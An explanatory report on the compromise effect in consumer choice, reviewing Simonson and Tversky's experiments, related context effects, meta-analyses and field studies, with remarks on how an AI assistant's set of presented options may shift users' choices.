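# The Compromise Effect: How the Range of Options Shifts Choice Toward the Middle, and What It Means for AI Assistants

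## What is the compromise effect?

The compromise effect is the tendency for an option to gain a larger share of people's choices, relative to a rival, when a new extreme option makes it the middle one. Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar, reported it in 1989, and the early experiments used consumer goods such as cameras and calculators. Psychologists and economists class it among the context effects, in which the choice between two things depends on what else is available. The effect matters to any composer, meaning whoever selects, describes and orders the options a person sees at one time, such as a shopkeeper, a financial adviser or an AI assistant.

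Suppose a bakery owner asks an assistant how to grow the business and gets three plans: a cautious one to open a weekend market stall, a moderate one to open a second shop, and a bold one to open three new shops on borrowed money. Now suppose the assistant had replaced the bold plan with one to open ten new shops in two years. The stall and the second shop haven't changed, so an owner who preferred the stall has no obvious reason to switch to the second shop. Would some owners switch anyway? If the assistant instead dropped the stall and added the ten-shop plan to the other two, the three-shop plan, originally the boldest, would become the middle option.

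Testing the compromise effect requires a definition of "middle." The effect applies to options that trade off two or more attributes, as the bakery plans trade safety against possible profit and cameras trade a low price against quality. Suppose each attribute is scored so that higher is better. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Option y lies between x and z if neither x nor z dominates the other and y's score on every attribute is between theirs, ties included. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues (2023), in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, know of no work on the compromise effect that uses any other definition. The middle option need not be halfway between the other two. A $240 camera can lie between a $170 camera and a $470 one, although its price is much closer to the lower one.

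### Two cameras, then three

Those are roughly the prices Simonson and Tversky used in an experiment in *Choice in Context* (1992). They gave students questionnaires with pictures and catalogue descriptions of real 35mm Minolta cameras. One group chose between two cameras, and another group chose among those two and the top-of-the-line model.

| Camera | Price | Two cameras (n = 106) | Three cameras (n = 115) |
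|---|---|---|---|
| Minolta X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Minolta Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Minolta Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | not in the set | 21% |
| Relative share of the 3000i against the X-370 | | 50% | 72% |

The first three rows give absolute shares, the percentage of all choosers who picked each camera. The last row gives a relative share, calculated only among those who picked one of the two cameras other than the 7000i. With three cameras in the set, that is 57 / (57 + 22), or 72%. The rise of 22 points is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

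Simonson and Tversky found the same shift in a follow-up study that tested whether the expensive camera had simply taught the second group something about the market. Everyone looked through five cameras, including these three, before choosing from the set of two or the set of three.

### What a third camera ought to do

This result is hard to reconcile with value maximization, the standard theory of consumer choice. In the theory, as Tversky and Simonson state it in *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993), each option has a value to the chooser, who picks the option with the highest value. Adding a third camera to the set would therefore never reverse a person's preference between the first two.

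It follows that adding an option cannot raise the absolute share of an option already in the set, a principle called regularity. Anyone who picks the middle camera out of three values it above both of the others, so they would also have picked it over the basic camera alone. The people who choose it from three are therefore a subset of the people who would choose it from two.

The raw figures in the Minolta study violate regularity, since the middle camera's share rose from 50% to 57%. But a seven-point difference between groups of 106 and 115 people has a standard error of nearly seven points, so it could easily be due to chance. Simonson and Tversky based their argument on relative share.

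Regularity allows an option's relative share to rise. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, give an example in which buyers split 50/50 between a cheap and a medium camera, then 25/50/25 once an expensive one is added. The medium camera's relative share rises from 50% to 67%, while its absolute share stays the same. This can happen if a quarter of the buyers like the expensive camera best, the cheap one second and the medium one least. Those buyers switch from the cheap camera to the expensive one, everyone else chooses as before, and every buyer is maximizing value.

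That ranking is a little odd, though. People who choose the most expensive camera presumably care about quality, so without it most of them should choose the second-best camera rather than the worst. The new camera should therefore take most of its customers from its neighbour. Simonson and Tversky express this expectation as the betweenness inequality: if y lies between x and z, then y's share relative to x should not rise when z joins the set. In other words, a new extreme should reduce its neighbour's share proportionally at least as much as that of the option at the far end. If the 21% who chose the 7000i had all come from the 3000i, the split would have been 50/29/21 and the 3000i's relative share would have dropped to 37%. If they had come equally from both cameras, it would have stayed at 50%. Instead it rose to 72%, and the basic camera lost much of its share.

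So the camera result violates betweenness. It also refutes value maximization if the ranking condition holds, but not otherwise, because value maximization implies betweenness only under that condition. Here, the condition is that people who like the top camera best are at least as likely as everyone else to prefer the middle camera to the basic one. Davis-Stober and colleagues regard its plausibility as a matter of judgement. A buyer might, for instance, want either the best autofocus or no frills, and see nothing in between as worth another $70.

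Even if everyone in the Minolta study who chose the top camera, the 7000i, would otherwise have bought the basic one, the split would have been 29% basic, 50% middle and 21% top. That gives the middle camera a 63% share relative to the basic one, still short of the observed 72%. Sampling error could explain the remaining gap. But value maximization would then fit the result only if the great majority of people who chose the top camera ranked the middle one last, which is hard to believe.

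Market shares describe groups, and a group can show a compromise effect even when nobody in it does. (The reverse can happen too.) In an example adapted from Davis-Stober and colleagues, there are equal numbers of two kinds of customer, whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. The first kind dislikes the middle camera and chooses it over the basic one only 20% of the time. When a top camera is added, these customers split 45/10/45 among the basic, middle and top cameras. The second kind likes the middle camera, chooses it over the basic one 80% of the time, and splits 17/66/17 among all three. Adding the top camera slightly lowers the middle camera's share relative to the basic one in both groups, from 20% to 18% and from 80% to just under 80%. When the groups are combined, however, that share rises from 50% to 55%, because the top camera draws away far more of the customers who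 dislike the middle one. This mixture produces a shift of only five points, against 22 in the Minolta study, but it is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions about anyone's psychology from market shares.

The literature has not always distinguished these measures. Davis-Stober and colleagues separate a weak compromise effect, in which the middle option gains relative share, from a strong one, in which it gains absolute share. Only the strong version necessarily violates regularity. It also has less empirical support. Cai and Pleskac (2023), in *Where are the context effects?*, pooled 23 papers and found that the compromise effect shifts relative shares robustly but absolute shares only weakly. In this report, "compromise effect" means the weak version unless otherwise noted.

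Simonson and Tversky call the underlying tendency extremeness aversion. People find an option less attractive when it lies at an end of the set, which the two researchers explain by saying that people give disadvantages more weight than advantages. The aversion can apply to only one end, as when buyers avoid the lowest quality but not the highest price. Simonson and Tversky call this case polarization.

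### Attraction and similarity

Two other context effects resemble the compromise effect. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021) compare all three using road bikes in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*. In a version with invented figures, one bike weighs 7 kg and costs $3,000, and another weighs 9 kg and costs $1,500. The 9 kg bike is the target, the option whose share should rise when the set changes. Adding a third bike that weighs 11 kg and costs $600 makes the target the middle option. A compromise effect occurs if the target then gains share relative to the 7 kg bike.

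Suppose the shop instead adds a bike at 9.5 kg and $1,600, which is worse than the target on both weight and price, though still cheaper than the light bike. Hardly anyone will buy it, but it makes the target look good by comparison. This is the attraction effect, and the inferior bike is a decoy. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) describes the effect. In one of Simonson and Tversky's tests, students could keep $6 or trade it for an elegant Cross pen, and 36% chose the pen. When a second, unattractive pen was added, 46% chose the Cross. The statistical evidence from that single test is thin, but it illustrates the effect. Because so few people choose a decoy (2% here), a target that gains relative share almost always gains absolute share too, so an attraction effect normally violates regularity.

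The third possibility is a bike at 6.8 kg and $3,150, which is nearly identical to the light one. It takes customers from the light bike but not from the target, so the target gains share relative to the light bike even though nobody likes the target more than before. This is the similarity effect. In the textbook example, a traveller is equally likely to take a blue bus or a taxi. If a red bus is added and she doesn't care about colour, she takes each bus 25% of the time and the taxi 50%. Her choices are still rational, but of the trips she makes by taxi or blue bus, the taxi's share has risen from 50% to 67%.

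Yang and Brandenburger use the same numbers in their camera example and remark that the two effects have the same form. Telling a compromise effect from a similarity effect therefore requires knowing the options' positions as well as their shares. The effects can also be opposite for a middle option, since a new extreme takes customers from the neighbour it resembles if similarity dominates but helps that neighbour if compromise does.

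Adding an expensive option can raise sales of a cheaper one without a compromise effect, though the two are easy to confuse. The retailer Williams-Sonoma used to sell one bread-baking machine at $275 and later added a larger one at $429. Few people bought the new machine, but sales of the old one almost doubled. Simonson and Tversky explain this by contrast, meaning that the more expensive machine made the cheaper one look like a bargain. It was not a compromise effect because, with only two machines, there was no middle option.

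### A popular middle option is not enough

The most common mistake is to conclude that the compromise effect is at work because most customers choose the middle tier of something. The effect occurs when the middle option gains share relative to a rival, which can happen without it being the most chosen, and the reverse is also true. Even technical work can encourage this confusion. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes the effect as the middle option becoming the most chosen one, and proves that a certain rule for adding up an option's rankings on its attributes can never produce that result.

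Suppose a software firm sells basic, standard and premium subscriptions, and customers split 15/60/25 among them. Standard is the most popular, and its share among customers who choose either basic or standard is 80% (60 out of 75). If 80% would also choose standard when only those two tiers were sold, adding premium has not changed standard's relative share, so there is no compromise effect. Now suppose another firm's customers split 70/30 in favour of basic when there are two tiers, and 45/35/20 when there are three. Standard is still in second place, but its share relative to basic has risen from 30% to 44% (35 out of 80), which is a sizeable compromise effect.

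Some people also prefer middling things. A diner who wants a medium-hot curry will order it whether or not the menu has anything hotter, because she is responding to the curry rather than its place on the list. We can test this by changing the options at the ends of the list and seeing whether her order changes.

The bakery owner's assistant has the same problem as the software firm. If most owners pick the moderate plan, that may only mean moderate plans suit most bakeries. To test for a compromise effect, someone would have to randomly assign owners to two groups, offer one group only the stall and the second shop, and offer the other group those two plans plus a bolder third. They would then compare how each group's choices split between the stall and the second shop.

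## What did the first experiments show?

The idea of testing for a compromise effect came from remarks participants made after a different experiment. In 1983 Huber and Puto, two of the researchers who had discovered the attraction effect, added somewhat inferior products to pairs of competing products. Afterwards, participants told them that the product next to the added one felt like the "safe" or "compromise" choice. That product looked better than the added one, but it had also become the middle option. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) asked whether the middle position would be enough to attract people to a product when the set included no inferior one.

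He expected it would. People often don't know how much they care about one attribute relative to another, and he proposed that they then choose the option they can best justify. A shopper torn between picture quality and a low price can say that the middle television offers some of both. The similarity effect implied the opposite, so his prediction could easily have failed.

### Two ways to put an option in the middle

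A pilot with 147 marketing students found a strong effect. Simonson then ran a larger experiment, Study 1, with 372 students at three universities in the American Southeast. The students imagined they were shopping for themselves and chose from 12 sets of products. Each product was described by little more than two numbers, such as a calculator's number of functions and its chance of needing repair within two years. The questionnaire had three versions, so different students saw different sets of the same kind of product.

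For televisions, he started with a $299 model with a picture rating of 80 and a $350 model rated 85. Some students also saw a $146 model rated 65, and others a $503 model rated 100. He placed the added models far from the original pair so that they would take few customers from the models nearest them. The $299 television had a 48% share as the middle option, but only 23% as the cheapest of three. The $350 television had 51% as the middle option and 43% as the most expensive, a smaller difference that could more easily be due to chance.

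For calculators and mouthwash, he lined up five products and showed each group three neighbouring ones, as if sliding a window along the line. These are the results for calculators:

| Functions | Chance of repair | First window (n = 124) | Second window (n = 126) | Third window (n = 121) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 5% | | |
| 16 | 3% | 48% | 26% | |
| 24 | 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 | 7% | | 29% | 40% |
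| 40 | 9% | | | 24% |

The 16-function calculator got 48% of choices when it was the middle option and 26% when it was the most basic. The 32-function calculator got 40% as the middle option and 29% as the most advanced. The 24-function calculator only partly fits this pattern. It did better as the middle option (45%) than as the most basic (36%), but it did best as the most advanced (47%). That 47% came from the first group, where hardly anyone chose the 8-function calculator and nearly all the choices went to the other two.

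For this reason, absolute shares from different windows are hard to compare. In 1992, Simonson and Tversky returned to these data and looked at pairs of calculators that appeared in two windows. The 16-function calculator's share relative to the 24-function one was 51% when the 16-function calculator was in the middle and 37% when the 24-function one was. The 24-function calculator's share relative to the 32-function one likewise fell from 61% to 47%. Both drops are barely statistically significant.

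The results are also the opposite of what we would expect from value maximization. Moving from the first window to the second removes the 8-function calculator and adds the 32-function one. If extreme products mainly compete with their neighbours, both changes should help the 16-function calculator, because it loses a close rival and the new model takes customers from the 24-function one. Instead, its share relative to the 24-function model fell by 14 points. A simple taste for moderately complicated calculators can't explain this drop either.

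Across the eleven products Simonson tested, an option's absolute share was on average 17.5 points higher when it was in the middle. Nine of the eleven differences were significant, one of them only at the looser 10% level. The eleven include batteries and an apartment for which the extreme option was displayed but unavailable. Individual results varied a lot because the rival options changed from set to set. One mouthwash had a 47% share when it was in the middle, and 52% and 11% in the two sets where it was at an end.

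He also accounted for individual tastes. Before choosing, the students had rated how important each attribute was to them, and he included those ratings in a statistical model of their choices. Being in the middle still multiplied an option's odds against a rival by about 1.9.

### Choices that the class would judge

If people choose the middle option because it is easy to defend, they should choose it more often when they expect to have to defend it. Simonson tested this by randomly assigning the students in Study 1 to two groups. One group read that their answers would be totally confidential and that they should not write their names on the questionnaire. The other group read that a booklet would list everyone's choices by surname, and that the class would evaluate the choices and might ask for reasons. These students printed their names and initialled every page where they made a choice.

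The middle calculator has an expected advantage for someone who doesn't know whether the class values functions or reliability. Because it offers a fair amount of both, it won't be very far from anyone's favourite, even if no one likes it best.

In the pilot, which used a similar warning, the compromise effect was significantly stronger among students who expected the class to judge them. In Study 1, the two groups differed by an average of only 2.6 points, which was not significant. Simonson attributed this to the warning being less convincing at two of the three universities. Across the whole sample, students in the public condition rated their chance of having to justify a choice at only 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.2 in the confidential condition. At the experimenter's own university, where the warning was more convincing, it did strengthen the compromise effect significantly.

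This explanation is plausible but not conclusive. Picking out one university after the overall result failed is a weak test, because some subgroup will often show the expected pattern by chance. The warning also strengthened the attraction effect in the full sample of Study 1, so it was strong enough to influence some choices. Together, the two experiments give mixed evidence that accountability increases the compromise effect.

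Another study suggests why the result might be mixed. Simonson asked 100 psychology students to predict how a marketing class would react to each choice. They thought the class would be less likely to criticize an option when it was in the middle, but they didn't think it would be any easier to justify. A middle option isn't the best on either attribute, so someone defending it has no single strong point to make. When he asked whom they would criticize more, 65 named a student who tends to avoid middle options and 35 named one who tends to choose them. The students described middle choices as safe and as a sign that the chooser had considered both attributes, but they also called people who make them "wishy washy" and said they were "settling for mediocrity."

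So the goal of avoiding criticism clearly favours the middle option, but the separate goal of having a good argument may not. Some people may even want their reasons to stand out. In *The role of explanations and need for uniqueness in consumer decision making*, Simonson and Nowlis (2000) found that buyers with a strong need to be unique tend to make less conventional choices when they have to explain them.

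### Thinking aloud

To see how people came to choose the middle option, Simonson paid 23 graduate students $5 each to think aloud while choosing. He excluded two who kept falling silent. In the three product sets with a middle option, 71% of the transcripts that ended with a middle choice were longer than the median, compared with 32% of those that ended with an extreme choice. Students who chose the middle were also more likely to call the decision difficult and to mention both the advantages and the disadvantages of what they chose. Most of them gave the option's position as their reason, saying things such as "I'll take the middle alternative."

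Simonson concluded that people use the middle option as a tie-breaker. They choose it when weighing the attributes doesn't settle the matter, rather than as a shortcut to avoid weighing them. The transcripts fit that account, but they come from only 21 people, and thinking aloud may itself prompt people to look for a reason they can state.

### From pairs of numbers to catalogue products

When a calculator is described by only two numbers, people might rely on its position among the options because they have little else to judge it by. Simonson and Tversky tried to make their materials more realistic. They ran 22 experiments, some on the compromise effect and others on attraction and related kinds of contrast, with between 100 and 220 people in each. Most participants were business students, and the rest studied psychology. All the tests compared different groups of people, so nobody chose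 from both versions of a set.

Many of the products, including the cameras described earlier, came with pictures and text from a retail catalogue. In an experiment on paper towels, students could handle the towels. In several others, students knew that some of them would receive the item they chose. The researchers also repeated several problems with business executives.

The portable grill experiment also used the sliding window. The five grills ranged from 4 pounds with 160 square inches of cooking area to 16 pounds with 400 square inches, so a bigger grill was also heavier. The middle grill got 40% of choices in the first window, 44% in the second and 47% in the third. No grill at either end of a window got more than 31%.

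The 280-square-inch grill was offered to all three groups. Its share was 29% as the largest option, 44% as the middle one and 26% as the smallest. Among people who chose either the 220 or the 280-square-inch grill, the share choosing the 220 fell from 58% when it was the middle option to 38% when it was the smallest. This shift and the corresponding one between the 280 and 340-square-inch grills were both statistically significant, although each group had only 70 to 77 people. The range the researchers chose in effect determined which grill was most popular, with the 220 leading in one group, the 280 in another and the 340 in the third.

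### When adding a middle option favours the top

People choosing among the grills showed extremeness aversion at both ends. When the options differed in quality and price, Simonson and Tversky often found polarization instead, with people avoiding only the low-quality end. Their clearest example used three cassette players, a basic Emerson and two Sonys. Separate groups chose from each pair and from all three.

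| Options in the set | Emerson, $39.99 | Mid-line Sony, $64.99 | Top Sony, $149.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson and mid-line Sony (n = 51) | 45% | 55% | |
| Both Sonys (n = 57) | | 40% | 60% |
| Emerson and top Sony (n = 57) | 51% | | 49% |
| All three (n = 58) | 9% | 48% | 43% |

If people disliked both extremes, the mid-line Sony should gain share relative to each of the others when all three are available. Its share relative to the Emerson rose from 55% to 84%, but its share relative to the top Sony rose only from 40% to 53%, an increase that could be due to chance.

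The comparison between the last two rows is more striking. When people could choose only between the cheapest and most expensive players, 51% chose the Emerson and 49% the top Sony. When the mid-line Sony was also available, 48% chose it, 43% chose the top Sony and 9% chose the Emerson. Most of the mid-line Sony's share came from the Emerson, which lost 42 points, while the top Sony lost six. Adding a middle option therefore moved choices up the range as well as into the centre. Among people who chose one of the two extremes, the top Sony's share rose from 49% to 83%.

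Brand may have contributed to this result, because the cheap player was the only one that wasn't a Sony. But the researchers found the same pattern with products that had no brand names. Given a choice between a dental plan that covered 50% of costs for $130 a year and one that covered 90% for $240, 57% of participants chose the cheaper plan. When a third plan offered 67% coverage for $180, only 31% chose the cheapest plan, 24% chose the new one, and 45% chose the most generous, up slightly from 43%.

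An experiment with binoculars shows how much depends on the price of the middle option. The original pair magnified 7 times for $20 and 17 times for $44, and their shares were 45% and 55%. Three other groups could also choose binoculars that magnified 12 times, at a different price for each group:

| Price of the 12x binoculars | 7x, $20 | 12x | 17x, $44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the set | 45% | | 55% |
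| $28 | 12% | 53% | 35% |
| $32 | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| $36 | 5% | 24% | 71% |

At $28 the middle option was a good deal and became the most popular. At $36 it was a poor one, and the share choosing the strongest binoculars rose from 55% to 71%. Contrast probably accounts for part of that rise, since moving from 12x to 17x then cost only $8, while moving from 7x to 12x cost $16. At $32, however, the two steps cost the same, and the weakest binoculars still lost most of their share while the strongest lost none. With about 40 people in each group, the rise to 71% could be due to chance. The shift in relative share from the low end to the high end is better established, since Simonson and Tversky found it significant in six of seven comparisons across dental plans, binoculars and computers.

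They had no firm explanation for why people avoid low quality more than high prices. They guessed that quality is the purpose of a purchase and price only a means to it, so the lowest quality of three seems less acceptable than the lower quality of two. If so, polarization should favour whichever attribute people consider more important, even when price isn't involved. They found some support for this with bets. When participants had only two options, a 25% chance of winning $800 and a 65% chance of winning $150 were about equally popular. Adding a bet in between reduced the $800 bet's share from 51% to around 30%, while the $150 bet's share was between 42% and 59%, depending on which bet was in the middle. Participants considered the probability of winning more important than the amount, and polarization favoured the bet they were more likely to win.

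In a later doctoral thesis on consumer choice, Evangelidis found that adding intermediate options can reduce preference for the option that is best on the more important attribute, the opposite of what the guess implies. However, in the 19 studies reported in *The Upscaling Effect*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) found that even an option inferior to everything else in the set can increase the share of the higher-quality option.

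Because of polarization, adding a middle option can have a different effect from the one intended by the person designing the set of options. A shop that adds a mid-priced model for cautious buyers may mainly draw sales away from its cheapest model. Simonson and Tversky warned managers that a new middle product will hurt the cheap brand more than the expensive one.

An assistant that adds a moderate plan between a cautious and a bold one could face a similar problem, although none of these experiments used plans. If a bakery owner treats growth as the main goal, as buyers seem to treat quality, the cautious plan may lose the most. If she cares more about the chance of success, as participants did with the bets, the bold plan may lose the most.

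## How large and how reliable is the effect?

The early experiments produced shifts of very different sizes, so researchers have pooled the results of many experiments to find out what is typical.

### What the pooled experiments show

Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt (2011), in *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, combined 83 comparisons from 13 studies. Percentages are awkward to average because a rise from 5% to 15% is a bigger change than a rise from 50% to 60%, so they used odds, meaning an option's share divided by its rivals' share. For each comparison, they took the log of the target option's odds when it was in the middle and subtracted the log of its odds when it wasn't.

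The Minolta cameras illustrate both measures. To measure the change in relative share, we compare the middle camera with the basic camera alone. Its odds rose from 1 (50/50) to about 2.6 (57/22), a difference in logarithms of 0.95. To measure the change in absolute share, we compare it with all other cameras. Its odds then rose only from 1 to about 1.3 (57/43), a difference of 0.28. Neumann and colleagues estimated both measures together, gave more weight to more precise comparisons, and accounted for the tendency of results from the same study to resemble each other.

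Controlling for research design raised both measures on average. The effect did not differ significantly between undergraduates and other people, or between experiments that showed each person one version of a set and those that showed several. Sample size didn't matter either. That is mildly reassuring, because small studies tend to report larger effects when researchers leave their failures unpublished, but 13 studies are too few to rule out such selective publication.

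*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) later expanded the same researchers' analysis to 142 observations. It found that people choose middle options significantly more often than other options, but that the strength of the effect varied with the design of the experiment, by up to three times the average. The effect tended to be weaker for trade-offs between price and quality, for nondurable products, and in experiments that compared a pair of options with a set of three. It tended to be stronger when options differed on more attributes, when attributes weren't numerical, when the added option was at the high-quality end, and when people wanted the product for practical use rather than pleasure. With this much variation, the average is a poor forecast for any particular set of options.

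The average also combines experiments that measure the effect in different ways. Some measure the change in a target's absolute share, some measure the change in its relative share, and others count how many people choose the middle option. The 2016 analysis found that these measures can lead to very different effect sizes, and even to opposite conclusions about which conditions strengthen the effect. The count is the hardest to interpret because many people might have chosen the middle option anyway, as with the software firm's popular standard tier.

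The weaker result for price and quality fits the polarization that Simonson and Tversky found. In the 2011 analysis, adding a high-quality option moved more people from the cheap end to the middle than adding a low-quality option moved from the expensive end. Neumann and colleagues connect this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Other researchers have found loss aversion to be weak or absent for money spent on purchases. Adding a luxury model should therefore increase sales of a shop's mid-priced model more than adding a very basic one.

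The evidence is less clear on how extreme the new option has to be. Neumann and colleagues found no sign that the distance between the options affected the result. In a later experiment, which Lang (2026) cites in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, Padamwar, Dawra and Kalakbandi found a stronger effect when the target was closer to the centre of the range.

### Gaining relative share without gaining customers

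Cai and Pleskac found a weak effect on the target's absolute share in data with 29,538 observations of three context effects. This matters a great deal to anyone designing a set of options to get more people to choose the target, because adding an extreme option can make the target more popular relative to its original rival while also drawing some people away from the target.

If a fraction *e* of people choose the new option, and the target's relative share among everyone else is *r*, then its absolute share is *r* × (1 − *e*). Suppose half of people choose the target from a pair, and adding an extreme option raises its relative share to 60%. The target's absolute share rises to 54% if 10% of people choose the new option, but falls to 45% if 25% do. The break-even point is about 17%.

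So a composer who mainly wants fewer people to choose the cautious option can succeed even if no more people choose the target. To get more people to choose the target, a composer needs to add an extreme option that few people will pick, or replace an option instead of adding one.

Neumann and colleagues also found that gains in absolute share are more likely when an experiment compares two triplets (sets of three options) than when it adds a third option to a pair. Replacement probably explains this. The target has two competitors in both triplets, so it doesn't lose customers merely because the set has grown. The comparison also combines two changes: the target moves into the middle and its rival moves out of it. It therefore fairly estimates the effect when a shop swaps its cheapest model for a luxury one, but overstates the effect when the shop adds the luxury model and keeps the cheapest.

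An increase in an option's share from one triplet to another doesn't violate regularity either, because regularity applies only when one set contains all the options of the other. Neumann and colleagues nonetheless concluded that the compromise effect can violate regularity, particularly for durable products.

Even relative share can mislead if researchers calculate it carelessly. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, found a common error in experiments that repeatedly show people two triplets. Suppose both triplets include cars A and B, with A in the middle of the first and B in the middle of the second. Someone chooses A 30 times and B 20 times from the first triplet, A 15 times and B 10 times from the second, and the third car the rest of the time. This person prefers A to B by the same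 60/40 ratio in both triplets, so there is no compromise effect.

Many researchers, however, add up the choices from both sets before calculating the share. The middle car won 30 times in the first set and 10 times in the second, which is 40 out of 75, or 53%. The share is above 50% only because the first set contributes twice as many choices, but it looks like a small compromise effect. The correct method is to average the middle car's shares in the two sets (60% and 40%), which gives 50%. Adding up the choices first can also hide a real effect.

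When Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalysed five published studies of context effects, with 738 participants in total, at least a quarter of the results changed qualitatively. Part of that change came from using absolute share to test the attraction effect. The error doesn't affect the camera and grill experiments, because Simonson and Tversky calculated the share separately for each set, but it makes some of the later psychological literature less reliable than it looks.

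### Choices that cost money

In most of these experiments, people didn't pay for what they chose. Lang reviewed articles in the top 30 marketing journals up to September 2025 and found 134 tests of the compromise effect. Only 17 of them (13%) had at least one group of participants who both received the chosen product and paid for it. Twenty-two tests (16%) let people decline to buy anything, and two took place in a real market. Experiments on context effects in general have become more realistic. Up to 2015, 3% of them required payment, and since then 12% have.

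Lang still gives the compromise effect the highest of four ratings for practical relevance. This rating requires at least one significant result under each of several realistic conditions, but the results can come from different studies. The rating therefore indicates that the effect can occur in realistic settings, but not how large it is there.

A direct comparison suggests that the effect is much smaller. In *How Product Assortments Affect Buyer Preferences*, Müller, Kroll and Vogt (2009) tested it on female students in Germany, using real brands of toothpaste and shampoo. In the first study, 75 students imagined shopping and chose either between a cheap and a medium brand, or among those two and a premium brand.

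The second study had a different group of 233 students, who received €8 two weeks in advance so that it would feel like their own money. They made seven decisions about each product at varying prices, and could always decline to buy. At the end, each student drew a numbered ball to determine which decision was binding, and had to pay for any product they had chosen in it.

| | Medium brand's share, two brands | Medium brand's share, three brands | Premium brand's share |
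|---|---|---|---|
| Toothpaste, imagined | 48% | 79% | 5% |
| Shampoo, imagined | 51% | 81% | 5% |
| Toothpaste, binding | 25% | 36% | 2% |
| Shampoo, binding | 26% | 35% | 1% |

The medium brand gained about 30 percentage points in the first study, where the choice was imaginary, and about 10 in the second, where it was binding. Adding the premium brand multiplied the odds that students would choose the medium brand over the cheap one by more than five in the first study, but only by about 1.6 to 1.7 in the second. Hardly anyone chose the premium brand, so most of the medium brand's gain in relative share was also a gain in absolute share.

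Real money may not account for the whole difference. The second study also introduced repeated decisions, changing prices and the option not to buy, any of which could have weakened the effect. Lang cites an experiment by Dhar and Simonson in which the option not to buy was enough to weaken it. The 10-point gains are also less certain than they look, because Müller and colleagues pooled several decisions from each student as if they were independent and left out decisions not to buy. Lang lists three later papers. Binding choices reduced the effect in two by Müller's group, but a 2022 paper by Guo found no clear difference.

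*The (Un)compromise Effect* (Ekström, 2018) also reports evidence from a Chicago hospital's charity appeal, which sent 63,494 fundraising letters, most of them by email. One group's letter suggested gifts of $10, $50 or $100, and another's added $250 and $500, which put $100 in the middle. Everyone could also write in a different amount. In the first group, 0.04% of recipients gave exactly $100, compared with 0.12% in the second.

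The threefold increase is based on few people, about 8 in a group of 19,595 and 26 in a group of 21,952. The longer list also roughly doubled the number of people who gave anything. Among donors, the proportion giving $100 rose only from about 18% to 27%, which could be due to chance. Autumn letters produced $100 gifts at a higher rate and made up more of the second group, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Ekström still found the same pattern in the spring and autumn mailings separately.

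A third group's letter suggested only $10 and $500, and its members gave $100 just as often as those who saw it in the middle of the list. The experiment is good evidence that the range of suggestions affects what people give, but weaker evidence that people are drawn to a visible middle option.

### Recent experiments

More recent work adds evidence but doesn't settle how large the effect is. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,063 participants on subscriptions to AI services. Adding one advertising-supported plan between a limited free plan and a paid plan encouraged free users to move up and paying users to move down. With two such plans, free users still moved up, but paying users were more likely to stay.

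This shows that a new middle option can attract people from both sides. It is weaker evidence for the compromise effect, because the option that gained was the new one. The new plan may also just be a good deal, since one version offers the latest features free with advertisements.

*Seemingly More Extreme*, a paper with nine studies and 9,671 participants, tested extremeness aversion more generally and found that people choose objectively more extreme options from larger sets. A larger set is more likely to have several options near each end, so someone can pick a fairly extreme one without picking the most extreme. An assistant that adds two very bold plans instead of one might therefore lead a bakery owner to choose a bolder plan than the moderate one, although these experiments involved consumers choosing from ordinary sets of options.

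Some of the best-controlled evidence concerns estimates instead of choices. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports seven studies, most of them preregistered, with 5,279 participants. Participants adjusted a number they had been considering, within a limit set by the researchers. In one study, people were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum was 6 than when it was 15. The limits were obviously irrelevant to the right answer, so the result supports a general reluctance to go to an extreme, but it doesn't measure how many people would switch products or plans.

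Nudging people to choose an option may also make them use it less. Lang cites longitudinal studies of decoys, defaults and the compromise effect by Polman and Maglio (2024), which found, according to their title, that such nudges "increase choosing but decrease consuming." If that applies to plans, someone who puts together a set of plans and counts only choices will overestimate the benefit of steering people toward the target plan.

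### The dispute over realistic products

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) presented the sharpest challenge to context effects in *The Limits of Attraction*. They suspected that the attraction effect depends on describing products with numbers, such as a durability rating of 7.2, so they ran 19 studies with products people could taste, see or recognize, including drinks, hotel rooms and films. Adding an inferior decoy raised the target's share in three studies, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in fourteen, although only one of the decreases was statistically significant. They also failed to replicate five earlier attraction experiments with more realistic products, including two by Simonson and Tversky.

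Frederick and colleagues then tested the role of numbers directly. Participants chose between a safe bet and a risky one, sometimes with a decoy that was slightly worse than the risky bet. The decoy raised the risky bet's share from 14% to 28% when the chance of winning appeared as a percentage, but only from 24% to 26% when it appeared as the shaded part of a wheel. A second experiment gave similar results.

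Huber, Payne and Puto, who discovered the attraction effect, replied that it occurs only if people notice that the target is better than the decoy and the decoy isn't repulsive. Simonson made similar points. This objection is reasonable for a study in which the decoy was a mouldy orange, but less convincing for the bets. Participants rarely chose the decoy in either format, which suggests they could see it was inferior on the wheel too. Lang adds that the critics' studies were unrealistic in other ways, such as not requiring payment, so they can't show that the effect is absent from real markets.

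None of the 19 studies tested the compromise effect, which may be less vulnerable to this criticism because it doesn't require anyone to notice an inferior decoy, and because the 2016 meta-analysis found it to be more likely with non-numerical attributes. But people do need to see that one option lies between the others, which is easier with three prices than with three flavours of drink. Lang lists experiments on whether pictures and verbal descriptions weaken the attraction effect, but none that test this for the compromise effect. This gap matters for AI assistants because they often describe plans in prose.

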